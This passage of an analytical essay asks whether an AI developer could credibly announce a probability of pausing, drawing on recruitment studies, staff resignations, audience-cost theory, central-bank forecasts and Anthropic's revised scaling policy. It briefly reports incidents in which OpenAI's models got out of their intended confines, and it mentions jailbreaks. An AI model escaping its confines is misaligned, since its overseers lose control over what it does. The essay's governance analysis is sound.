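A high figure might also help Developer A recruit. No experiment has tested how applicants respond to an AI company's announced likelihood of pausing, but economists have measured how other workers respond when an employer describes its social aims.

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Vanessa Burbano offered real short-term jobs on two online marketplaces. She told some workers, chosen at random, about the employer's social responsibility, then observed what pay each worker would accept. Workers who received the message asked for about 12% less on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do brief tasks for small sums, and about 44% less on Elance, a marketplace for freelancers.

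For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a firm and advertised jobs to more than 1,100 job seekers, varying the wage and whether the advertisement presented the work as socially oriented. The social message increased the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% wage increase would have. It also attracted more productive workers who made fewer mistakes.

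These results make it plausible that a company can attract good people by stating an aim they admire. But frontier researchers differ from the workers in these studies because they choose among very large offers and can ask friends inside a company what it is really like. A pause could also cost employees a good part of their pay, while an employer's charitable work costs them little. AI researchers disagree about pausing, whereas almost everyone approves of charity.

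In another experiment, reported in *The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance* (2021), Burbano hired online workers and told some of them where the employer stood on a contested political question. Those who disagreed became less motivated, but she found no significant gain among those who agreed. If researchers reacted the same way to a high likelihood of pausing, Developer A would demotivate its growth-minded staff and gain little effort from the worried ones, although it might still attract more worried applicants.

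An admirable message can also make people behave worse. List and Momeni, in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, found that roughly a fifth more workers shirked their main task when the employer told them about its charitable giving. They attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to do something bad. Extrapolating from online piecework to AI research is speculative, but staff who believed that their company would stop if things became dangerous might feel less need to look for danger themselves.

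### What Anthropic's staff told outsiders

The nearest real case is how Anthropic's employees described its original scaling policy to Oliver Habryka. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that he had more than a dozen conversations with employees about what he saw as the company's broken promise not to push forward the state of AI capabilities. Many disputed that Anthropic had made that promise, but in almost every conversation they told him that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

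Habryka's main written example is a 2023 exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger dismissed such criticism as "exceedingly lazy takes". He answered that the conditions were very clear and pointed to the passage that committed Anthropic to pausing when its safety measures fell behind.

When Habryka brought this up in 2026, Hubinger replied that he had been answering a claim about what the text contained. The text did set out conditions, he said, and nobody in that exchange had asked whether Anthropic might later change them. He added that he had always said the case for such policies depended on governments turning them into regulation. He now thought this extremely unlikely, so he considered it right for Anthropic to change course.

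Habryka found this evasive. He argued that the most important condition was ultimately whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because if they didn't, they would change the policy. He compared Hubinger's answer to assuring a worried user that a website's privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then rewriting the policy a week later and sharing them. He also pointed out that the prediction market he and Hubinger had made on the security commitments had no exception for Anthropic revising them.

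Hubinger is right that Anthropic's policy stated conditions and always allowed for revision. But Habryka's word "actually" suggests he was asking how likely the company was to honor its pledge, and you can't tell that from the policy's text. A researcher deciding whether to work there would need an answer to that question.

The dispute shows that some employees vouched for the policy to outsiders in a community from which Anthropic recruits, but not that anyone joined because of it. One commenter on Karnofsky's post said that many people had relied on the promise to pause and made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky guessed that such claims were at least partly true, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who made important plans as a result. He had not encountered such promises firsthand, though he had worked at Anthropic for only about a year.

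Even a list of names would leave the size of the effect uncertain. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 might have valued its policy, its research, its pay and its colleagues, and might well have joined even if Anthropic had made no implied promise to pause. The best evidence would be the numbers of job applications and accepted offers before and after Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, compared with those at another company over the same months. Anthropic has not published these numbers.

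Habryka also thinks that the idea of conditional pauses drew people into jobs outside the companies. He estimates that around 60% of talent and funding in AI safety moved toward plans for developers to make commitments that tests could trigger. Evaluation groups such as METR were central to those plans. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, replied that only two or three of its current employees had come from full-time technical safety jobs. After another commenter listed more than a dozen with longer ties to the field, Barnes explained that she had used a narrower definition. Karnofsky added that interest in testing models came before the idea of conditional commitments and had other justifications. The 60% is one person's impression, but a promise to pause under certain conditions did give people a reason to work on measuring those conditions.

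Pausing could also hurt recruitment. Karnofsky expected that a unilateral pause in the political climate of early 2026 would probably improve other developers' fundraising and hiring. Amodei argues, by contrast, that responsible practices attract staff. Both could be true, because candidates may admire a company for being willing to pause and still prefer to work at one that is training its next model.

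### Why people left in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 7, 2026, after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He believed Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were locked in a race because they thought no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

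Jacob Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that his stock options would have vested, or become his to keep, two months later. Resigning cost him money, which is evidence that he was sincere. His resignation also shows that large financial incentives do not stop every employee from leaving, although one case is weak evidence of how most employees would weigh them.

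Two current employees publicly supported parts of what Coxon said. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees also usually own the most shares, so if he is right, the staff who are most worried often have the most to gain from the company's growth. They could welcome a high announced likelihood of pausing and still lose money because of it.

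Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about ten days before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames competition for pushing every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He thought the public would never find the political will to restrain AI while only insiders could see what the companies were doing. Many safety researchers he knew felt trapped because, if their company stopped, less conscientious people would take its place.

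David Robinson, who left OpenAI after three and a half years, complained instead that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 product launches (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as its systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures.

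None of these departures can be traced to a stated likelihood of pausing. Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause more than six months before Coxon and Benton left. Both cited the race, and Benton also cited the lack of outside scrutiny. Coxon resigned within a week of Anthropic's disclosure that it had paused some training, so the pause was evidently not enough to keep him. Robinson published his criticism within two weeks of OpenAI's second halt.

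Robinson's argument also gives worried researchers a possible reason to dislike a high figure. Both of OpenAI's halts followed incidents in which its models got out of their intended confines. A company that expects more such incidents should expect to pause more often, so a high figure might reflect poor prevention as much as caution. A researcher choosing between two employers would want to know whether each expected to pause before something went wrong or afterward.

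A low figure might not surprise staff much. Coxon described an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which people had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. Employees who think this way already assume that their company won't pause, so if Developer A announced a 2% chance of pausing, probably few would leave over the number itself.

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged researchers who prioritize safety to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He acknowledges that people inside these companies have far more information and resources to do good with. But he argues that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship, and he doesn't expect sufficient regulation in time. Bengio is also hiring. He founded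 LawZero, a non-profit developing AI intended to be safe by design, and in the essay he invites readers to help with such work.

If many people followed this advice, the companies they left might become less likely to pause. Suppose half of Developer A's 300 worried researchers resigned. Their share of the research staff would fall from 30% to about 18%, and managers would hear fewer objections when a test result was alarming. Karnofsky writes that most of a scaling policy's effect depends on the company having some people who take it seriously. Bengio could reply that such people have worked inside the companies for years without slowing the race much, and that they might achieve more outside. Benton hopes to do so by assessing the companies independently. Whether these employees would achieve more by staying or leaving depends on how much influence they have over a decision to stop, which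 outsiders can seldom see.

### What staff demand once inside

Employees can use a company's public statements in arguments with its managers. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's policy helped in this way with defenses against "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The defenses required work from many teams that had other priorities, and some team members had their own ideas about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes the company gave this work higher priority because the policy stated the goal clearly.

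A bare likelihood is less useful to employees than a policy that requires certain protections. Under such a policy, an engineer can point out that a protection is missing. If Developer A has announced only a 20% chance of pausing, she can't demand a pause, because the announcement also implies an 80% chance of carrying on. She can ask what test results the estimate assumed and whether the latest ones have changed it. If the company updated its figure regularly, staff could ask at each update.

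Staff are in the best position to notice a false figure, but they may risk their jobs by saying so in public. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, though nobody has reported any connection to a pause. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report violations to the authorities, and publishing a materially misleading figure could be a violation. One commenter on Karnofsky's post, who evidently knows Anthropic well, thought a dozen people would readily resign and blow the whistle if the company hid evidence of danger to avoid regulation.

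The largest collective demand in 2026 was *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of several companies published in late July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that society might need to buy time, but that every company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone.

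As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter asked for preparations that would make a later slowdown possible. It did not ask any employer to pause, so people could sign without thinking that the time for a slowdown had come. One OpenAI signatory wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping". Another, Leo Gao, wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally, which implies that he thought his own employer was very unlikely to do so. OpenAI announced within a month that it had halted some reinforcement learning, a much smaller step than the slowdown Gao had in mind.

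By the evening of July 28, Andrew Trask had estimated what share of each company's staff had signed. He counted names by searching the letter's website and took the number of employees from LinkedIn, where people list their own jobs. Thezvi reproduces his figures:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
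| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The employee numbers are the weak part of this estimate. People who leave a company don't always update their LinkedIn profiles, contractors may list themselves as staff, and some employees have no profile. If LinkedIn overstated Anthropic's workforce by a quarter, the true share of its employees who signed would be about 12%. Google's share is the hardest to interpret because its signatories included people outside DeepMind, such as staff at Google Cloud. Google as a whole employs well over 100,000 people, and fewer than 0.2% of them had signed.

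The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably too large for such errors to explain. It is consistent with Anthropic attracting people who worry about AI risk, although the letter doesn't show whether its old policy had anything to do with that. Signing may also have been easier at Anthropic, where Amodei and several co-founders signed. Both companies endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed it too, so most employees who signed were hardly defying their employer. Even so, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made that day, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

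The total later passed 1,300, and Coxon was among those who signed by name. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to the letter. The timing makes this plausible, but the summer's security incidents would have given both companies reason to stop some work even without the letter.

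## Does publishing a figure bind the developer to it?

Suppose Developer A announces a 40% chance of pausing in the next 12 months, and its managers then have to decide whether to pause after a worrying test result. They may be more willing to pause than if they had announced nothing, because they don't want to look inconsistent. A probability creates less of this pressure than a pledge does, and it is harder to see where the pressure applies.

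### What a probability leaves to be consistent with

Suppose the managers expect the company to lose 8 units from a pause that would avert harm they value at 5 units. Without a pledge, they would continue. If they had pledged to pause in this situation, continuing would break their word and lose them trust, so they would pause if they valued that trust at more than 3 units. If they had announced only a 40% chance of pausing, they could continue without breaking their word, because they had said that continuing was more likely.

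Critics would have more evidence to judge the company by if it revised its figure regularly. What they could infer from a revision would depend on the period the forecast covers. If it covers a fixed calendar year, and a pause is equally likely to begin at any time, a 40% chance in January falls to about 23% by July even if nobody has changed their mind. If the forecast always covers the next 12 months, the passage of time wouldn't explain a cut from 40% to 10%, so the company would need to give another reason. A worrying test result should normally make a pause more likely, so a company that cut its figure just after getting one would look as if it had never meant to stop.

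Outsiders can also look for preparations, though employees would probably be the first to notice if there were none. Suppose Developer A could spend 1 unit now on cash reserves and plans for reassigning staff, and save 5 units if a pause came. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a pause is above 20%. If the company announces 40% and prepares nothing, it is either badly managed or doesn't believe its own number.

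All this assumes that people remember the number. A journalist with little space may shorten "a 40% chance" to "may pause", which is true of almost any company and leaves managers no specific figure to be consistent with. Similarly, in September, one news report said OpenAI expected to pause again, while another said only that it hadn't ruled this out. A headline could also turn 40% into "plans to pause". If Developer A then didn't pause, the public would blame it for breaking a promise it never made. A developer that feared this would have a reason to publish a low figure or none.

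### The price of backing down

The best-known theory of consistency pressure comes from the study of war. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that leaders who make a public threat and then back down suffer politically at home, which he called an audience cost. This could help a leader in two ways. A bluffer would hesitate to risk that penalty, so a public threat is evidence of resolve. And a leader who didn't care enough about a dispute to fight over it might do so after making a threat, because backing down would now do political damage. A public pledge to pause could likewise show that a developer already intended to pause, or give it a reason to follow through.

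*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence, using experiments inside public opinion surveys. Some respondents read about a president who stayed out of a foreign crisis, and others about one who threatened to use force and then backed down. Respondents thought worse of the president who had made the empty threat. This penalty appeared across a wide range of conditions and grew as the crisis escalated.

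The experiments don't show whether the penalty is large enough to change what a leader does. Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* points out that Tomz did not compare it with what a leader would lose by going to war. Developer A's managers would face the same comparison. They would break a pledge to pause and lose 1 unit of trust, because pausing would leave them 3 units worse off.

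Historical cases provide less support for the theory. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders seldom made threats clear enough to bind them. They left the time, place and nature of their response vague, so if they later retreated, they could claim that the other side's action wasn't the kind they had warned about, or that a token gesture had fulfilled the threat.

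The public also cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to fight. When the public did punish a leader, it had usually wanted a hard line before the threat, so it is hard to tell whether people were angry about the inconsistency or the policy.

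Supporters of the theory reply that sensible leaders avoid threats they might have to abandon. The most severe audience costs would then seldom appear in the historical record, because leaders who feared them would not have made the threats. This is plausible, but it also makes the theory hard to test. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think they do so mainly because empty threats are bad policy.

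AI developers have left themselves similar discretion. Anthropic's pledge had an escape clause, and OpenAI's promise to pause "model development" did not specify how much work had to stop. Publishing a probability of pausing leaves a company even more discretion than a pledge does.

Investors who never wanted a pause would be relieved if Developer A kept training, whatever it had announced. People who wanted one would be angry, but many of them would have been angry without the announcement. The company would face an audience cost only from people who knew it had broken its word and minded that it had. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience cost theory implicitly requires a free press, because the public otherwise has no reliable way of learning whether a leader's foreign policy succeeded.

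### Central banks that forecast their own decisions

Central banks that publish forecasts of their own interest rates are the closest measured parallel to Developer A. They control the rate they are predicting, and they expect markets to respond to the forecasts.

*Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of statement a central bank can make about its future decisions. A "Delphic" statement, named after the Greek oracle, only forecasts the economy and the bank's likely response. In an "Odyssean" statement, the bank publicly commits itself, as Odysseus did by having his sailors tie him to the mast. In January 2012 the US Federal Reserve said it expected to keep interest rates exceptionally low until late 2014. Economists argued over whether this was a forecast that the economy would stay weak or a promise to keep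 rates low even if it recovered.

A central bank that makes an Odyssean promise to keep interest rates low will later be tempted to break it. If people believe the promise, they spend more now, which is what the bank wants. Once they have spent the money, the bank gains nothing more from its promise and would rather raise rates to control inflation. Only its reputation holds it to its word. A pledge to pause has the same weakness. It may quickly bring a developer trust, recruits and perhaps some restraint from rivals, but the developer has to pause only later, when it has already enjoyed most of the benefits.

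A central bank can still influence the economy by promising future policy. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, estimated that the Fed's Odyssean guidance (guidance that commits it to future policy) appears to have boosted the economy from late 2011, after the Fed began giving calendar dates. That suggests the public took the guidance as a commitment to some extent, even though it could be read as a forecast.

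It is harder to tell whether a bank feels bound by its forecast, because a bank that does what it predicted may simply have predicted well. Mirkov and Natvik (2016), in *Announcements of Interest Rate Forecasts*, studied the central banks of New Zealand and Norway, which had published interest rate forecasts the longest. They estimated the rate each bank would normally have set given the state of the economy and its own previous rate, then tested whether its earlier forecast explained any of the gap between that estimate and the actual rate.

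Mirkov and Natvik's 2013 working paper gives the details. In the simplest version of their model, a bank sets its rate by the formula

rate = (target + φ × previous rate + κ × earlier forecast) / (1 + φ + κ)

The target is the interest rate that economic conditions call for, φ measures the bank's reluctance to change its rate abruptly, and κ measures its reluctance to depart from its forecast. If κ is zero, the forecast has no influence on the rate. Mirkov and Natvik used 51 quarters of data for New Zealand and 25 for Norway. They tried three versions of the normal rule for each bank, and the estimate of κ was above zero every time.

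Their estimates imply that the earlier forecast had a weight of between 22% and 34% in the decision, after they removed whatever part of the forecast followed from the previous rate. So if a bank had forecast a rate 0.25 percentage points higher than its previous rate would have suggested, it then set a rate about 0.06 to 0.08 points higher than it otherwise would have. In the third quarter of 2008, for example, one of the rules implied a rate of 5.5% for Norway, but Norway's central bank set the 5.75% it had forecast in June.

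The earlier forecast may seem to matter only because the bank knew something that the simple rules left out. To check this, Mirkov and Natvik replaced the rules with each bank's own published estimate of the current quarter's rate. The weight on the earlier forecast fell to about 11% in New Zealand and 2% in Norway, and the Norwegian result was only marginally significant. When they used the original forecasts, without removing the part that followed from the previous rate, the New Zealand effect had the wrong sign. But this check may be too strict, because a bank's estimate of its current rate probably already reflects any reluctance to depart from the earlier forecast. Controlling for that estimate would then hide some of the effect.

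Another check supports their interpretation. If Norway's central bank simply disliked surprising the markets, market expectations should have influenced it before it began publishing forecasts in 2005. Mirkov and Natvik found no significant influence, although they had only 23 quarters of data. They also tested their method on simulated banks that had almost no reluctance to depart from their forecasts, and it didn't detect any.

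The evidence therefore suggests that publishing forecasts of its own behavior can bind an institution slightly. Norway's bank seems to have felt some pressure to follow its forecasts even though it published them with uncertainty bands, partly to stress that they depended on events. But only the previous quarter's forecast had a detectable effect at either bank. If AI developers behaved the same way, a likelihood that Developer A published in January would have little effect on its decisions by autumn unless it kept updating the figure.

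The pressure on Developer A would probably be weaker still. When a developer gives a 40% chance of pausing and keeps training, no one can measure how far it missed, as they can when a central bank forecasts a 3% rate and sets 3.25%. A bank also risks little by sticking to its forecast, because it can correct a slightly wrong rate at its next meeting. Stopping the largest training run for a month might cost a developer billions of dollars, so a mild wish to look consistent would affect its decision only if the arguments for and against pausing were already almost balanced.

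### Emissions targets that companies missed

Corporate climate targets show that a company may face little penalty even for breaking a pledge. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) covers 1,041 companies that promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. It includes only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's emissions of at least one main type.

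| What happened to the target | Companies | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received media coverage of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 0 | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the company had not disclosed the outcome by 2021. One such target belonged to Finnair, Finland's national airline. When 2020 came, Finnair's financial statements didn't mention it, and the airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Some companies may have dropped a target to adopt a more ambitious one. But Jiang and colleagues calculate that, among companies whose target for cutting total emissions disappeared, 63% would have missed it.

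On average, companies that missed their targets saw no significant change in their share prices, their environmental ratings, the tone of their media coverage or the number of environmental proposals from their shareholders. Yet companies' ratings and coverage had improved when they first announced these targets. Jiang and colleagues describe this as an opportunity for a "free lunch". They checked whether investors had reacted earlier, as progress slipped, or had made allowances for the pandemic, but neither explained the result.

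The press reported the failures of only three companies, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three had admitted the failure in their own reports. After headlines about their failures, Kraft Heinz's shares did almost 6% worse than expected over about two weeks, and FedEx's about 4% worse. Two cases are too few to show that the articles caused the falls. But the press seems to have noticed only companies that admitted failing, and Jiang and colleagues worry that candid companies may suffer more than those that keep quiet.

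In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a price on carbon, a smaller share of companies met their targets, because more targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may have found it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. But they found that fewer targets disappeared in countries with a freer press and among companies whose emissions attracted more media coverage.

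These companies made pledges, so if anything they should have felt more bound than a developer that had only given a probability. The central banks' forecasts seem to have had more influence largely because people were checking them. Since 2003 New Zealand's bank has printed its previous forecast beside its new one, and traders lose money if they misjudge it. Hardly anyone kept track of a thousand climate targets set years before. A handful of frontier AI developers would be much easier to watch, and Developer A could make it easier still by showing its old figures alongside each new one.

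### People who predict their own behavior

Asking people to predict their behavior sometimes changes it. In an experiment that the psychologist Steven Sherman published in 1980, a caller asked students to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. Nearly half said they would. When another caller made the request a few days later, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of students who hadn't made a prediction. The predictions were too optimistic, but making one apparently left many students more willing to help.

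Later results are mixed. A small study in 1987 found that people were more likely to vote after predicting whether they would, but a much larger replication in 2003 found no effect. Announcing a goal can also backfire. In experiments that Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues published in 2009, students put less work into career goals after someone else had noticed those goals, perhaps because the recognition already felt like progress.

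One laboratory game more closely resembles a company addressing its rivals. In Tingley and Walter's *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (2011), some players decided whether to enter a market and others decided whether to fight the entrants. The defenders could send threats that cost nothing. The threats deterred some opponents in the early rounds, and defenders who had made them became more eager to fight, even though the threats did not bind them. But the students in the laboratory decided alone and for small sums, while a developer's managers would have to answer to a board and investors.

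### What the pledge did inside Anthropic

Anthropic's original scaling policy is the best available test of consistency pressure at an AI company, although it implied a pledge and gave no probability. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that when he helped develop the idea in 2023, he expected companies to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard they had publicly linked to safety. He didn't rely on commitments being ironclad.

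This seems to have worked when the standard was within reach, as it was for defenses against jailbreaks. But Karnofsky writes that the urgency disappeared at the next level, which seemed out of reach without something close to a pause. Staff could either attempt long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

The pledge also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because its policy would then require it to pause or slow down. Karnofsky thought that could be extremely damaging to the company and do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards would be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

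This account helps justify his revision, but it is also unflattering to his employer, which makes it more believable. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited the same perverse incentive as one reason for the change. Outsiders can't easily check whether the incentive affected any particular decision.

A stricter pledge could therefore make a pause less likely. In the first example of a pledge, Developer A had a 16.5% chance of pausing. If it made the pledge harder to escape, the chance of honoring it might rise from 60% to 90%. But its managers might respond by interpreting the tests more generously, reducing the chance that they declare the condition met from 25% to 10%. If the chance of a pause when the condition isn't met stayed at 2%, the overall chance of a pause would fall to 10.8% (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02). The public would also know less about how dangerous the model was.

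Companies in the emissions study may have behaved the same way, since those under more pressure to meet their targets were more likely to let them disappear. Publishing only a likelihood of pausing should distort testing less, because no test result would oblige the developer to stop. Its managers might be tempted to adjust the likelihood instead.

The pledge did make the policy slow to change. Karnofsky began pushing for the revision in February 2025, and Anthropic released it a year later. He calls this a very long and effortful process, and says "we can revise anytime" doesn't describe it accurately. The pledge itself probably caused less than a year of delay, since Anthropic was also preparing its first Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its safety goals. The delay in changing the policy's wording also doesn't show that Anthropic would have paused if a model had crossed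 the threshold during that year.

Anthropic changed less conspicuous promises more easily. One critic who compared successive versions reports that later ones omitted its early promise to plan its finances around a possible pause, and that Anthropic neither announced the removal nor included it in the list of changes. The critic also notes that in May 2025, a week before releasing a model that needed stronger protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level of protection so that it no longer covered theft by some of its own employees. If this account is right, consistency pressure protected the most closely watched promise much better than the others.

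Anthropic could have kept the implied pledge until it was about to bind, then used the escape clause. Karnofsky thought this might have been defensible, but he preferred to act early because other companies would have taken a last-minute change as a sign that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He also thought the pledge might bind fairly soon. His reasoning would also apply to a published likelihood. Developer A would find it easier to defend a cut from 40% to 5% in a quiet month than in the week after a failed test.

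### The dispute over trust

Anthropic was criticized even though it acted early. Williams and Freund write that some people lost trust in its commitments because it had let them think the pledge to pause was binding. Most newspapers presented the revision as a retreat from the company's central safety promise. The press had barely noticed hundreds of missed and vanished climate targets, but Anthropic was much better known and, like FedEx and Kraft Heinz, had announced the bad news itself.

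Oliver Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, which he considered unworkable, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking a promise. He also found it very hard to keep a non-adversarial relationship with Anthropic after so many failures to set reasonable expectations. His reaction is some evidence that audiences care whether a developer keeps its word, as well as about the substance of its policies.

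Karnofsky wants people to judge a revision by whether it improves the policy, without presuming that any loosening is bad. He worries that if companies can't correct a mistaken commitment without disgrace, they will be afraid to admit mistakes. Habryka answers that a company that can change a commitment at any time hasn't made one. They disagree partly about what a commitment is for. Karnofsky wants it to focus effort on reducing risk, which it can do even if it can be revised, while Habryka wants it to show what the company will do.

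Nobody has measured how much the loss of trust hurt Anthropic. The commercial damage can't have been ruinous, since the company was preparing to go public four months later. Investors had little reason to mind a change that made a long pause less likely. People who followed AI safety closely minded most, and Anthropic depends on some of them as recruits and on others as credible outside judges of its work.

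Williams and Freund were unhappy about the revision at first, then came round to a qualified defense of it. They consider what Anthropic could have done if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place:

- It could have kept the pledge and paused. By its own reasoning, it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research.
- It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause. It would then have had an incentive to argue that its models added little to the risk from other companies' models, even if they added a lot.
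- It could drop the pledge, explain why, and introduce other measures.

They prefer the last, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments on paper that a company won't follow. This is a good argument for revising a pledge that has already lost its force, but it doesn't excuse Anthropic for letting people believe in the pledge for more than two years. If the company had said in 2023 how likely it thought it was to honor the conditions it had set, people could have judged how much to rely on those conditions.

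If Anthropic had put the chance of honoring its pledge's conditions at 30%, busy teams might have felt less urgency about meeting them. But Karnofsky credits the policy's influence mainly to its publicly declared goals, not to the threat of a pause, and the Roadmap keeps such goals. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments but that missing them would reflect poorly on it. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to provide a strong incentive to meet them. He compares the change to trying to beat your own best time in a race instead of the world record. Some people at Anthropic were less sure that the new goals would be as powerful, and he accepts that the question is open.

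Karnofsky had also seen a regular publication influence decisions without anyone threatening to pause. In 2025 Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed its protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons met its standard. When staff later considered changing these protections or exempting a customer from them, someone often pointed out that the company would have to explain the decision in the next update. Karnofsky thought this discouraged changes that increased risk but didn't rule any of them out. If every few months Developer A republished its likelihood of pausing, its managers might be similarly reluctant to lower it without a good reason, though they could still keep training.

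## Can the announcement change the probability it reports?

Responses to Developer A's announcement may change how likely the company is to pause, so an honest forecaster needs a figure that will still be right after people respond to it. As before, r(q) is the resulting probability when the announced figure is q. Even r(0) may differ from the baseline, because people may also respond to an announced 0% chance of pausing.

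### Four ways people might respond

A high figure makes a pause more likely if cautious rivals hold back, because Developer A then loses less by stopping, and less likely if opportunistic rivals speed up. If legislators drop a law because of the figure, Developer A loses an outside reason to pause, but if the figure convinces them that pausing is feasible, it may help the law pass. Worried researchers who join because of the figure will probably press for a pause when tests go badly, while employees with valuable shares may use the advance notice to organize against one.

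Consistency pressure pulls the probability of a pause toward the figure the company announces. Suppose the baseline is 20%, and the pressure moves the true chance halfway from the baseline to the announced figure. Then announcing q makes the true chance r(q) = 0.10 + 0.5q. Announcing 40% raises the chance to 30%, but announcing 20% leaves it at 20%. So consistency pressure alone doesn't make an honest forecast inaccurate. The weight of one half is invented, and is larger than Mirkov and Natvik's estimates for central banks' interest rate forecasts.

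The table compares this "reinforcing" response with three others, also invented.

| Response | Resulting probability r(q) | Self-consistent figures | Result of announcing 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | 0.10 + 0.5q | 20% | 30% |
| Opposing | 0.30 − 0.5q, or zero if q is above 0.6 | 20% | 10% |
| Rivals follow | 0.7 if q is at least 0.5, otherwise 0.1 | 10% and 70% | 10% |
| Regulators relax | 0.1 if q is at least 0.5, otherwise 0.7 | None | 70% |

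In the opposing response, the true chance of a pause falls five points for every ten that Developer A adds to its announced figure, perhaps because opportunistic rivals speed up. An honest company would still announce 20%, as in the reinforcing response, but exaggerating would make a pause less likely.

When rivals follow Developer A's lead, they hold back only if it announces at least a 50% chance of pausing. Their restraint makes it easier for Developer A to pause, and the chance that it does is 70%. If it announces less than 50%, they race, and the chance is 10%. Developer A would therefore be right if it announced either 70% or 10%.

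When regulators relax in response to a high figure, Developer A can't publish a correct one, even if it knows exactly how everyone will react. If it announces a 50% or higher chance of pausing, legislators drop a law that would have made a pause likely, so the figure is too high. If it announces a lower chance, they pass the law, so the figure is too low.

### Why a self-consistent figure usually exists

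Social scientists once thought this last problem might affect public forecasts in general. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public prediction can defeat itself. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, were more hopeful. So was Herbert Simon, whose paper that year considered election forecasts that might draw voters toward the leading candidate or the underdog.

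Both papers used a theorem from topology, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, to show that a forecast can influence an event and still be correct. For a single probability, the proof needs only a few steps:

1. Let d(q) = r(q) − q, the amount by which the true chance exceeds the announced one.
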